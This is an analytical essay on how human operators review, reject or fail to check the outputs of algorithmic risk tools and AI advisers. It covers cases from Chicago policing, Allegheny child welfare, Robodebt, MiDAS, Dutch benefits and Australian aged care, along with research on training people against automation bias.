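In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department sent its district commanders a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people at high risk of gun violence. The model estimated a person's risk of being killed by counting how many people arrested with him, and how many arrested with his associates, had later become homicide victims. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for RAND, a research organisation, in *Predictions put into practice*.

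Headquarters suggested that commanders use existing anti-gang programmes where possible, and otherwise left them to decide what to do. The researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and watched 48 presentations at COMPSTAT meetings, where commanders answer to senior officers for their results. Nobody mentioned the list in 33 of them. In nine, senior officers discussed it and offered guidance, such as letting beat officers take the lead, but the researchers saw no sign that they followed up. Most districts simply told officers to make contact with the people listed, by visiting them or approaching them if they happened to see them.

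People on the list were neither more nor less likely to be shot or murdered than similar people who were not on it. The city's homicide rate fell, but it had begun falling before the list existed. People on the list were 39 percent more likely to have some interaction with the police and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The last figure is based on nine arrested people from the list and five from the matched comparison group, so a few more or fewer arrests would have changed it considerably.

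The police department told the researchers that officers searched the list for suspects after a shooting. If that explains the arrests, officers were using a prediction of who might be killed to look for suspects. These groups overlap, and the researchers think the list may have helped police solve shootings, but a high score did not distinguish a violent man from one whose friends had been murdered.

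Even commanders who took the list seriously could not have prevented many deaths with it, because only 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims in the following year were on it. Ignoring this first version therefore did little harm, but headquarters had given commanders no good way to know that. The developers later said that 29 percent of the top 400 people on an improved list were involved in gun violence within 18 months.

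### Judges who depart from the score

Judges have clear authority to reject a risk score. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines felony sentencing in Virginia, which introduced a risk assessment in 2002. Judges there used it. In a 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones. But they found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

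One reason was that judges consistently treated young defendants less severely than the scores suggested, despite their high risk of reoffending. Even so, The Washington Informer reports that after the change defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and that their sentences were 12 percent longer than those of older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

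A judge may agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still make a considered choice to give him a shorter sentence, because she thinks his youth makes him less to blame. Another judge may not know enough to make that choice. If he doesn't know that the tool counts youth as a risk factor, he may take a high score as evidence of something else about the defendant. According to Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), only 29 percent of Virginia judges surveyed were very familiar with the tool they used, and 22 percent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it.

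Judges also use risk scores to decide whether to keep a defendant in jail before trial. Supporters hoped that these scores would sharply reduce the number of people in jail, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) notes that such reductions have been rare, largely because judges vary so much in how far they follow the recommendations. The paper cites Alex Albright's 2019 study of Kentucky bail decisions, which found that the gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants widened after the state adopted a risk-scoring tool. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants, who were therefore less likely to benefit from a favourable score.

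### Workers who rejected the right scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether staff could tell wrong scores from right ones. In 2016 the county's child welfare hotline introduced a tool that scored reports from 1 to 20. The tool also flagged a report if a child's predicted risk of removal from home was high enough, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a flagged report. For a time, the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros for some details of a family's history. Most of the errors in the scores were small, but some added or removed a flag. Researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

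De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers screened in 66 percent of flagged reports, but only 57 percent of those that should not have been flagged. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the first group but only 15 percent of the second, so the workers' extra concern was often justified.

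The workers had information that the tool lacked. They knew what the caller had said and could open the family's records, which were correct even when the tool received zeros. Many had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made decisions without the tool. New staff might therefore catch fewer errors.

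Fogliato and colleagues (2022) drew a more cautious conclusion. The fault did not affect reports at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that would have affected workers' decisions anyway. Only 41 reports had a wrong flag. Workers were more likely to screen in these reports than similar reports without a flag, but the difference was not statistically significant by the study's standard. Workers followed wrong flags less often than right ones, but the wrong flags may still have influenced them.

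The tool may have influenced decisions even when its flag was missing. After the county introduced it, workers screened in more of the reports that should have been flagged, even though the fault often hid the flag. Most of these reports still had fairly high scores, which alone may explain the increase. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that the tool had led workers to pay more attention to families' histories, and cite 2021 research by Ben Green and Yiling Chen on how risk assessments can change the way people decide.

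In Allegheny, unlike Kentucky, human judgement reduced the racial gap that the tool alone would have produced. If the county had investigated only the highest scores, it would have screened in 66 percent of reports involving Black children and 51 percent of other reports. The workers screened in 62 and 53 percent. They took other information into account rather than following the score differently for Black children.

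### Telling informed rejection from disuse

A worker makes an informed rejection when she has a reason to think that a particular output is wrong or does not justify the proposed action, whereas disuse requires no such reason. For example, a caseworker's objection that the tool lacks context would apply to every score it produces. If she instead objects that the score reflects the history of a parent the child no longer lives with, her reason is specific to that case, and a colleague can check it.

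Staff can have a specific reason for rejecting an output and still be mistaken, so an organisation also needs to know how often the rejected outputs were wrong. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, 200 of them wrong, and staff reject 200 answers. If staff accepted every answer, 200 errors would remain.

| Share of rejected answers that were wrong | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Errors left |
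|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 40 | 160 | 320 |
| 40 percent | 80 | 120 | 240 |
| 60 percent | 120 | 80 | 160 |

In the first row, the rejected answers are wrong exactly as often as the tool's answers in general, so staff do no better than if they had rejected answers at random. In the second row, staff pick out wrong answers at twice the rate expected by chance, but they still make more errors than if they had accepted every answer. Rejecting answers reduces total errors only when more than half of the rejected answers are wrong.

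To make this calculation, an organisation has to keep the output exactly as the operator saw it, along with the data and software version that produced it. Researchers could study the Allegheny fault only because they could compare the displayed scores with recalculated ones. The organisation should also record whether the operator looked at the output, because someone who never opened it has not rejected it. Recording the operator's judgement before the score appears also helps.

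Operators should give their reasons when they make each decision, and the form should separate "I think this forecast is wrong" from "I accept the forecast but would do something else". Otherwise the lenient judge in Virginia looks the same in the records as one who distrusts the tool. If only rejections require an explanation, busy staff will find it easier to agree, so the organisation should also ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances. It should also compare rejections across groups, since an overall total would have hidden the pattern in Kentucky.

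Outcomes are harder to record. A child welfare agency learns much less about families it screens out, because nobody investigates them. It can check whether anyone reports them again, or have experts review the cases, as a police force can with domestic violence ratings.

Records of rejected outputs miss some of the cases in which staff disregard a tool. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes child welfare workers who had no guidance on combining a risk assessment with their own judgement. Some of them manipulated the assessment. If a worker changes the answers until the score matches her opinion, the file will show no disagreement between her and the tool. An organisation can look for this by recording every change to the inputs and checking a sample of the changes against the case file.

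It can also compare decisions made with and without the score. In one large American county, a technical constraint allowed staff to see scores in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) use this difference to study the tool's effect, drawing on about 130,000 observations of people named in reports. If staff treated similar reports the same way in both sessions, they might be ignoring the score. But they might also have learned from the morning scores what to look for and applied it in the afternoon.

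## Organisations in which nobody could explain the output

The child welfare workers in Allegheny County could reject a wrong score because they had the caller's account and the family's records. Staff elsewhere have had to act on outputs without knowing what they were based on, have lost the power to change them, or have had no part in the decision. In some of these organisations, nobody else could explain the outputs either.

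### A high score without its grounds

The Dutch Tax Administration pays childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk classification model, trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications, to choose which applications staff should examine. According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a civil servant reviewed each high-scoring application by hand but got no information about why the score was high. Reviewers therefore had a reason to suspect the parent but didn't know what fault to look for. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score, a use of nationality that the Dutch Data Protection Authority later judged unlawful and discriminatory. A reviewer who knew that nationality had raised a score could have discounted it.

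Many families were missing some paperwork. Officials took the law to mean that a parent who could not prove part of her costs had to repay the whole benefit, and the country's highest administrative court supported this reading for years. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of about 230 families in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament kept pressing until a parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020. The government resigned the following month.

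Estimates at the time put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and that number has since grown. It includes some parents whom staff investigated because they used a childcare agency under suspicion, so it does not show how many people the scores harmed.

### Decisions without staff

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud, and the agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. Before the finding took effect, staff did not have to check whether an employer's typing error had caused the discrepancy or whether the claimant had the intent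 that fraud requires.

Robert Charette reported the results of the agency's later review in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. MiDAS had made 40,195 fraud findings without human involvement, and 85 percent of them were wrong. People had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44 percent were wrong. That is about 44,000 wrong findings in less than two years. The agency stopped making findings by software alone in 2015, the year claimants sued in federal court. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages for due process violations, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

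Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* notes that officials sent debt notices without human involvement in individual cases. Bill Shorten, then minister for government services, said in 2023 that the scheme had automated everything from matching data to demanding repayment, according to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*.

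The scheme's main error was to treat annual income as if it had been earned evenly through the year. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures, so the system divided them by 26. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. His annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system counts that A$1,000 as undeclared income in every fortnight he was on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a rule invented for this example), it calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, although he owes nothing.

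Before Robodebt, compliance officers could ask an employer for wage records before raising a debt. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. In November 2019 the government conceded in a test case, *Amato v. Commonwealth*, that a debt based on averaged income was invalid. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it recorded that the government had raised about A$1.7 billion in invalid debts against some 433,000 people.

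In a report quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2021), the Commonwealth Ombudsman said its 2017 investigation of the scheme had found problems with fairness, transparency and usability, many of which better project management, design, testing and support could have avoided. These were sensible criticisms of a badly run scheme, but the scheme also lacked a legal basis. The Royal Commission into the scheme found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law.

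### Formulas the organisation couldn't check

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person should receive from the state. Then the state's Department of Human Services introduced an algorithm. Nurses still filled in a questionnaire, but the algorithm used the answers to place each person in a group with a set number of hours. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not improved, and that the nurse who assessed her could not tell her why.

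The explanation came out only after Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and questioned the people responsible under oath. The software mishandled diabetes, and a coding mistake involving cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. A state judge blocked the algorithm in 2018 because the department had not properly notified the public before adopting it, a reason that would have applied even without the coding mistakes.

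The school district in Houston, Texas, bought its teachers' scores from SAS Institute, a software company. The system, EVAAS, compared pupils' test results with those expected from their earlier results and attributed the difference to the teacher. The district used the scores to help decide whom to dismiss, but SAS kept the source code secret and the district did not check its calculations. Teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The district could not easily correct a score either, because rerunning the analysis for one teacher could change the scores of others.

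The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed its due process claim to go to trial because teachers facing dismissal had no meaningful way to check their scores. He rejected the argument that using such scores was irrational, so the ruling provides little evidence about their accuracy. The district then agreed to stop dismissing teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify. The number of teachers harmed is unknown, because nobody could tell which scores were wrong.

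### Australia's aged care assessments

A more recent case is Australia's Support at Home program, in which a trained assessor interviews every applicant but cannot change the result. The program began on 1 November 2025 and pays for services that help older people stay in their own homes. The assessor enters the applicant's answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a structured digital questionnaire. One algorithm then assigns a funding level, and another determines how urgently the applicant needs help. An official called an assessment delegate issues the decision.

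The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* calculates that a one-level error raises or lowers a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

Assessors had expected to be able to correct such errors. HelloCare (2025), an Australian aged care news site, reports that official guidance from May 2025 let them accept or adjust the tool's result. But according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?*, officials told a Senate inquiry that the government had decided to remove this power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about a year before the guidance.

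The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's internal papers, released as *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), show that it issued a new manual on 31 October, the day before the program began. The manual limited overrides to residential care and certain short-term programs. Assessors were not to use the override function to move someone between levels of ongoing support, such as from level 3 to level 4. The software still had that function and prompted users for a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise any that broke the new guidance with the assessors' employers. A low override rate would therefore show only that assessors were following the manual.

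The algorithm has three layers. The first covers what a person can do, the second how well her needs are already met, and the third "compounding factors" that make her case more complex than others like it. In an email from October 2025, one official wrote that the tool was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. The official acknowledged in the same email that the regression equations for the third layer were not in the published rules. An assessor could therefore have read every rule and still been unable to work out why two similar people had received different levels.

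Assessors can describe a person's circumstances in free-text boxes, but the algorithm does not use that text. Julia Atkinson, a senior official, told the Senate that these notes help the assessor write a support plan once the funding level is known. If an assessor learned that a woman's husband did all the lifting and was about to have surgery, the assessor could mention it in the notes, but it would affect the funding level only if one of the structured questions captured it. When Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for, Atkinson replied that the delegate checked that the assessor had filled in the tool properly. That check can catch a wrong answer in the questionnaire, but not a fault in the formula.

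The department removed discretion because, it told the Senate, people with similar needs got very different help under the old system depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Overall, assessors placed about 20 to 25 percent of people in the highest of the old funding levels, but in some jurisdictions they placed up to 60 percent there. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between populations, but if assessors were inconsistent, giving them back the final say would bring back some of that inconsistency.

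The evidence that the algorithm could do better was weaker than the department's answers to assessors implied. If assessors asked how anyone could know that the algorithm would apply the correct outcome once they lost their discretion, the suggested answer in the department's talking points was that it had been built on data from over 22,000 assessments. The data came from a three-month trial in 2023, and the department had hired a firm called Taylor Fry to review it. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system that worked alongside human funding decisions. It wrote that its review did not cover whether the system was good enough to replace the human decision-maker, and it advised the department to validate the data further. It also found that assessors had seldom used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial.

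The number of people harmed is unknown. By the time of the Senate hearing, the department had received about 800 requests for review. It had finished 181 and changed the decision in 24 of them, or 13 percent. That percentage is not the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are unlikely to be typical, and many of those given too little may never have asked. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect results, but these don't show how common the problem is either.

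The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published an investigation on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he concluded the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, on explaining automated decisions and on auditing them. He did not test whether the funding levels were clinically correct. The department had published more about the algorithm three weeks earlier, but he was not yet sure that outside experts could reproduce a result from this material. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework ...".

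Anderson recommended a law allowing delegates to override a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The government has instead promised an independent review of both algorithms and, from January 2027, a review route for exceptional circumstances. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes a new function that lets assessors reopen an assessment and change the answers. This will help assessors correct mistakes, but those who think a result is too low may be tempted to change accurate answers until it rises, as some child welfare workers did with their risk assessments.

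### How the errors stayed hidden

In most of these organisations, the operator who first heard a complaint could do nothing about it. A nurse in Arkansas could repeat the number of hours but could not recalculate it. Supervisors might have noticed a pattern if several nurses had reported similar cases, but staff who can neither explain nor change a result have little reason to report that it looks wrong.

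The organisation then tended to answer complaints by pointing to the system. The Australian talking points did this for cases where an assessor disagreed with the result. They described how the algorithm turns answers into a funding level, then explained that the older person could request a reconsideration within 28 days. They gave the assessor no way to pursue her own disagreement.

Organisations can also blame the people who enter the data. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* criticises the department for holding assessors responsible for bad results that it forbids them to correct. The department is right that wrong answers produce wrong funding levels, but if it blamed every bad result on wrong answers, the formula could never be found at fault.

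Complaints that do get through may be treated as separate disputes. A department that raises one woman's funding after a review may still learn nothing about others with the same condition. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman criticised the health department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults. In the starker case of Robodebt, some tribunal members ruled from 2017, in individual cases, that averaging income could not prove a debt. An appeal would have put the question before a court, but the government did not appeal and went on averaging other people's income for more than two years.

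Courts and journalists could force answers from people whom ordinary complaints did not reach. The Arkansas lawsuit exposed the algorithm's errors because the people who had built and installed the software had to explain it under oath. In Houston, the district had to admit that it could not verify the scores. Both discoveries took years and depended on someone finding a lawyer.

These cases are a biased sample, because an organisation that corrects an error in its first week does not face a royal commission. They show how errors can persist, but not how often organisations catch them early, or whether errors go unnoticed more often in automated systems than in the human decisions those systems replaced. The old Australian assessments may have contained thousands of inconsistent decisions that nobody investigated because no single algorithm connected them.

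### Whether trained operators would have stopped the harm

Official inquiries often recommend more training. Whether it would have worked in these organisations depends on what well-trained operators could have done in each one.

| Case | What trained operators could have caught | What they could not have repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Scores raised by nationality, if they had seen the reasons | The rule that a partial failure of proof meant full repayment |
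| Michigan | Employers' errors and honest mistakes by claimants | Findings that took effect without reaching them |
| Robodebt | Debts that payslips disproved | A policy of raising debts from averages |
| Arkansas | Hours that plainly did not fit a patient's needs | The coding mistakes and the lack of public notice |
| Houston | Scores that conflicted with what they saw in class | A calculation that the district could not inspect |
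| Aged care | Wrong answers in the questionnaire | Funding levels that the law did not let them change |

Training looks most promising in Michigan. A claims examiner who knew what counts as fraud could have phoned the claimant, asked about the discrepancy and checked with the employer. The agency's figures offer some support, since 56 percent of the findings with human involvement were right, compared with 15 percent of those without. But the two groups may have contained different kinds of case, and the figures do not show how thoroughly anyone examined the cases. In the 44 percent that were wrong despite human involvement, some staff may have accepted whatever the software flagged, which would be automation bias, or they may have had too little information to do better.

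Whether better-trained operators would have helped with Robodebt depends on what their job would have been. If officers had collected wage records before raising each debt, as they used to, they could have based it on actual earnings, and the income averages would have done no harm. But this would have required many more staff, and the scheme was meant to save money by avoiding that work. If officers had only reviewed the averages on a screen, understanding them better would not have made the debts lawful.

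Some of Robodebt's operators did understand what was wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the Royal Commission that she had warned senior managers in 2017 that the scheme was raising debts people did not owe, but her warning made no difference to the policy. Her position was much like that of the KGB officers in London who did not believe the reports they were sending.

Protecting patients in Arkansas would have required both the authority to override the algorithm and knowledge of how it worked. A nurse could see, without understanding the software, that a woman who could not get out of bed alone needed more than 32 hours of help a week. If the nurse had been allowed to depart from the algorithm, she could have protected that patient. But she could not have discovered the coding mistake from one visit, and patients with less observant nurses would still have lost hours. The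 department also needed someone who could test the software on known cases and use a record of the nurses' disagreements with it to decide where to look.

In Houston, training and authority would not have been enough for head teachers to check the scores. A head teacher might have seen excellent lessons from someone with a poor score, or bad lessons from someone with a good one, but neither would have proved the calculation wrong, because the score measured pupils' progress in tests. Only someone with the code and the data could have checked it, so the district made its mistake earlier, when it agreed to base dismissals on a product it had no means of checking.

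The Dutch reviewers are harder to assess. If they had known that nationality raised the score, some might have ignored the score or objected. Others might have continued to examine the files they were given, find missing paperwork and apply the repayment rule. The rule caused much of the damage, and the people who applied it understood it and had the approval of judges. Explaining the model to the reviewers could have changed which families they examined, but not what happened to a family with an incomplete file.

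Aged care assessors already have some of the skills that the other organisations lacked, though perhaps fewer than the department assumed. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, relaying a report in *The Guardian*, says the department did not verify that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications. Better training should improve the answers assessors enter into the tool, but it would not help an assessor who has entered everything correctly and can see that the result is wrong.

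Nobody has the data to settle whether she should have the final say. The bill that senators have supported would let assessors overturn a result only when it underestimates a person's needs. That would protect people from being given too little, but any mistaken changes assessors made would increase spending, and more people might have to wait because the budget is limited.

Australia's rules for job seekers show that giving staff the legal power to decide differently isn't enough. A 2022 change in the law gave human decision-makers more discretion over whether to cancel a person's payments, but the system that handled cancellations did not include this step for over two years, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found that these cancellations were unlawful. Training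 staff to use their new discretion would not have prevented them, because the software cancelled the payments before anyone could exercise it.

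## What training changes and what it leaves unchanged

Training can help only where operators have the power to reject an output and some evidence to judge it by. Its effect then depends on what the course contains. A course might warn staff that people tend to defer to software, explain how models work, describe the mistakes their tool makes, have them practise catching planted errors, or teach them more about medicine or welfare law. Researchers have tested some of these approaches much more thoroughly than others.

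### Warnings about bias

In one of the experiments in Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges and map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. On average, students with the aid followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions and missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, whereas students without it missed 0.2 of the same six events.

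The aid announced 94 percent of events, but the students who used it estimated 81 percent on average. They still followed it when their instruments contradicted it, so a course that only lowers the staff's opinion of a tool may not change their behaviour much. Such a course could also discourage them from using a helpful tool. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to about 84.

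Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught people about automation bias and the errors it causes, rather than only warning them. This training reduced commission errors, in which people follow wrong automated advice, but not omission errors, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. This may be because an instruction on the screen reminds people of the training, while nothing prompts them when the system fails to flag a problem. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

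Warnings have done no better with chatbots. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people handle plausible but false answers and finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study it covers, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much they followed its diagnostic advice. In another, teaching people to consider sources made them more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims.

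The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is fair if "prevented" means eliminated, but Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced commission errors, and other researchers have reduced both commission and omission errors by letting trainees see a tool fail.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

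Someone who rejects more wrong outputs after a course may have learned to recognise errors, or may simply be rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of wrong outputs that the operator rejects, and F is the share of right outputs she rejects. The function z converts a share into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50 percent) is 0 and z(10 percent) is −1.28. If she rejects right and wrong outputs at the same rate, d′ is zero, whatever that rate is.

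Suppose a tool gives 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and an operator rejects half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. Her d′, which measures how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones, is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. The table shows two training courses that both raise H, the share of wrong outputs she rejects, from 50 to 70 percent.

| | Before training | After a course that makes her more suspicious | After a course that improves her judgement |
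|---|---|---|---|
| H | 50 percent | 70 percent | 70 percent |
| F | 10 percent | 22 percent | 10 percent |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.81 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| Right outputs rejected | 95 | 213 | 95 |

The first course catches ten more errors than the second but leads to about 118 more wrong rejections, a difference that a trainer who measured only H would miss. The first course is therefore better only if an uncaught error does at least about 12 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. That could easily be true where a rejection means that a second doctor looks at a scan, but it is much less likely where a rejection stops somebody's benefits.

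For example, in the study described earlier, in which tutors and lay people judged comments on praise, the tutors rejected more of the AI's wrong labels than the lay people did, but also more of its right ones. Calculated from the overall rates, d′ is about 0.4 for both groups, so the tutors were more suspicious but no better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

The formula for d′ assumes that an operator's doubts about right and wrong outputs form two bell curves of equal width. This may not hold in practice, so small differences in d′ mean little. Even a rough figure would still improve on current practice. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies of how people use AI advice, and list signal detection measures as the outcome of only one.

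### Practice with a tool that fails

The best evidence for any kind of operator training comes from psychologists in Berlin who used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, identifies the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the aid by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and recent trends, which each stay on the screen for ten seconds. Checking takes effort because the operator has two other tasks to do at the same time.

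Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students and later excluded one. They warned all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter gave feedback after each 20-minute unit to make sure they knew what they had missed.

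In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly but gave no alarm for the tenth. Eighty percent of the students who had received only a warning missed this fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced failures in training. The groups were small, so the difference is roughly eight people against two, but that is still a large effect from two missed alarms in training. The students who had experienced those failures also checked the system more often while all seemed well, with 19 clicks a minute against 14.

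When the aid missed another fault a little later, the two groups did about equally well. The warned students had learned from the first miss what the others already knew. Practice with failures may therefore teach operators only what they would learn on the job, but they learn it before anyone depends on them.

The training also had a narrow effect. Having seen the aid miss faults, the trained students looked out for missed faults but did not become more careful about its diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 percent of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which trainees were given wrong diagnoses instead. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but apparently did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. Doctors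 trained only on false alarms from a scan-reading tool might likewise pay no more attention to the scans it hadn't flagged.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger experiment on wrong diagnoses. Their 88 engineering students first learned to identify seven faults without the aid and had to pass a test. They were all told that the aid was reliable but imperfect and that they should always cross-check it. Half of them then saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen it fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

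An early failure affected how much the students checked the aid for longer than it affected how much they trusted it. Their trust fell sharply, then recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. Throughout the session, they looked at 97 percent of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92 percent for the other students. A manager who asked them how much they trusted the aid might have wrongly concluded that the lesson had worn off. The session lasted only about two hours, so the experiment can't show whether operators would still be checking months later.

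The study does help with a question that the mammography studies left open, which is whether people who accept a wrong output stopped looking at the evidence or looked and discounted it. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the readings that would have exposed it. The other five had opened every one, but four of them could not correctly say what the readings had shown when the researchers asked straight afterwards. Three of those four reported a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far too low. Only one student followed the aid despite knowing that the evidence contradicted it, and he could give no clear reason.

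Eleven people are too few to show how common each pattern is. But if some operators look at files without taking anything in, requiring them to open three before accepting a flag will not help. It may even hide the problem, because the log will show that they checked.

### Courses on how AI works

A general AI course is easier to arrange than a simulator with planted faults, and an organisation can reuse the course when it changes software. Two trials in Pakistan involved doctors who had taken such courses, and these trials are often relevant to claims about what the courses achieve.

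*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial most directly relevant to wrong outputs. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT. They had all completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

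Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those who received the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with the unaltered set and 76.1 percent with the flawed one. These averages include the three cases in which neither group received bad advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice reduced accuracy by about 29 points in the cases it affected. Doctors were also free to ignore ChatGPT, and only about 70 percent in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

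Doctors in the trial were still swayed by bad advice after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with, so we don't know whether the training made them any more resistant.

The other trial also did not measure the effect of training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes how researchers trained 60 doctors and then randomly gave half of them access to a language model. LUMS, the Pakistani university where the lead researcher works, reports average scores of 71 percent with the model and 43 percent without it, based on 58 doctors. Because both groups took the course, the difference measures what the model added. It also shows how far scores could fall if a course made doctors so wary that they stopped using the model.

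Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, tried a shorter course on 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Sixty-five became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate.

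The study had no control group, so it can't show what the lecture contributed. The exercise may be more useful than the lecture because it leaves a record of what each student thought before and after seeing the AI's answer. A teacher can show one of the 26 students that she ranked the correct diagnosis highly and then moved it down. The researchers recommend that teaching staff lead a discussion after the exercise.

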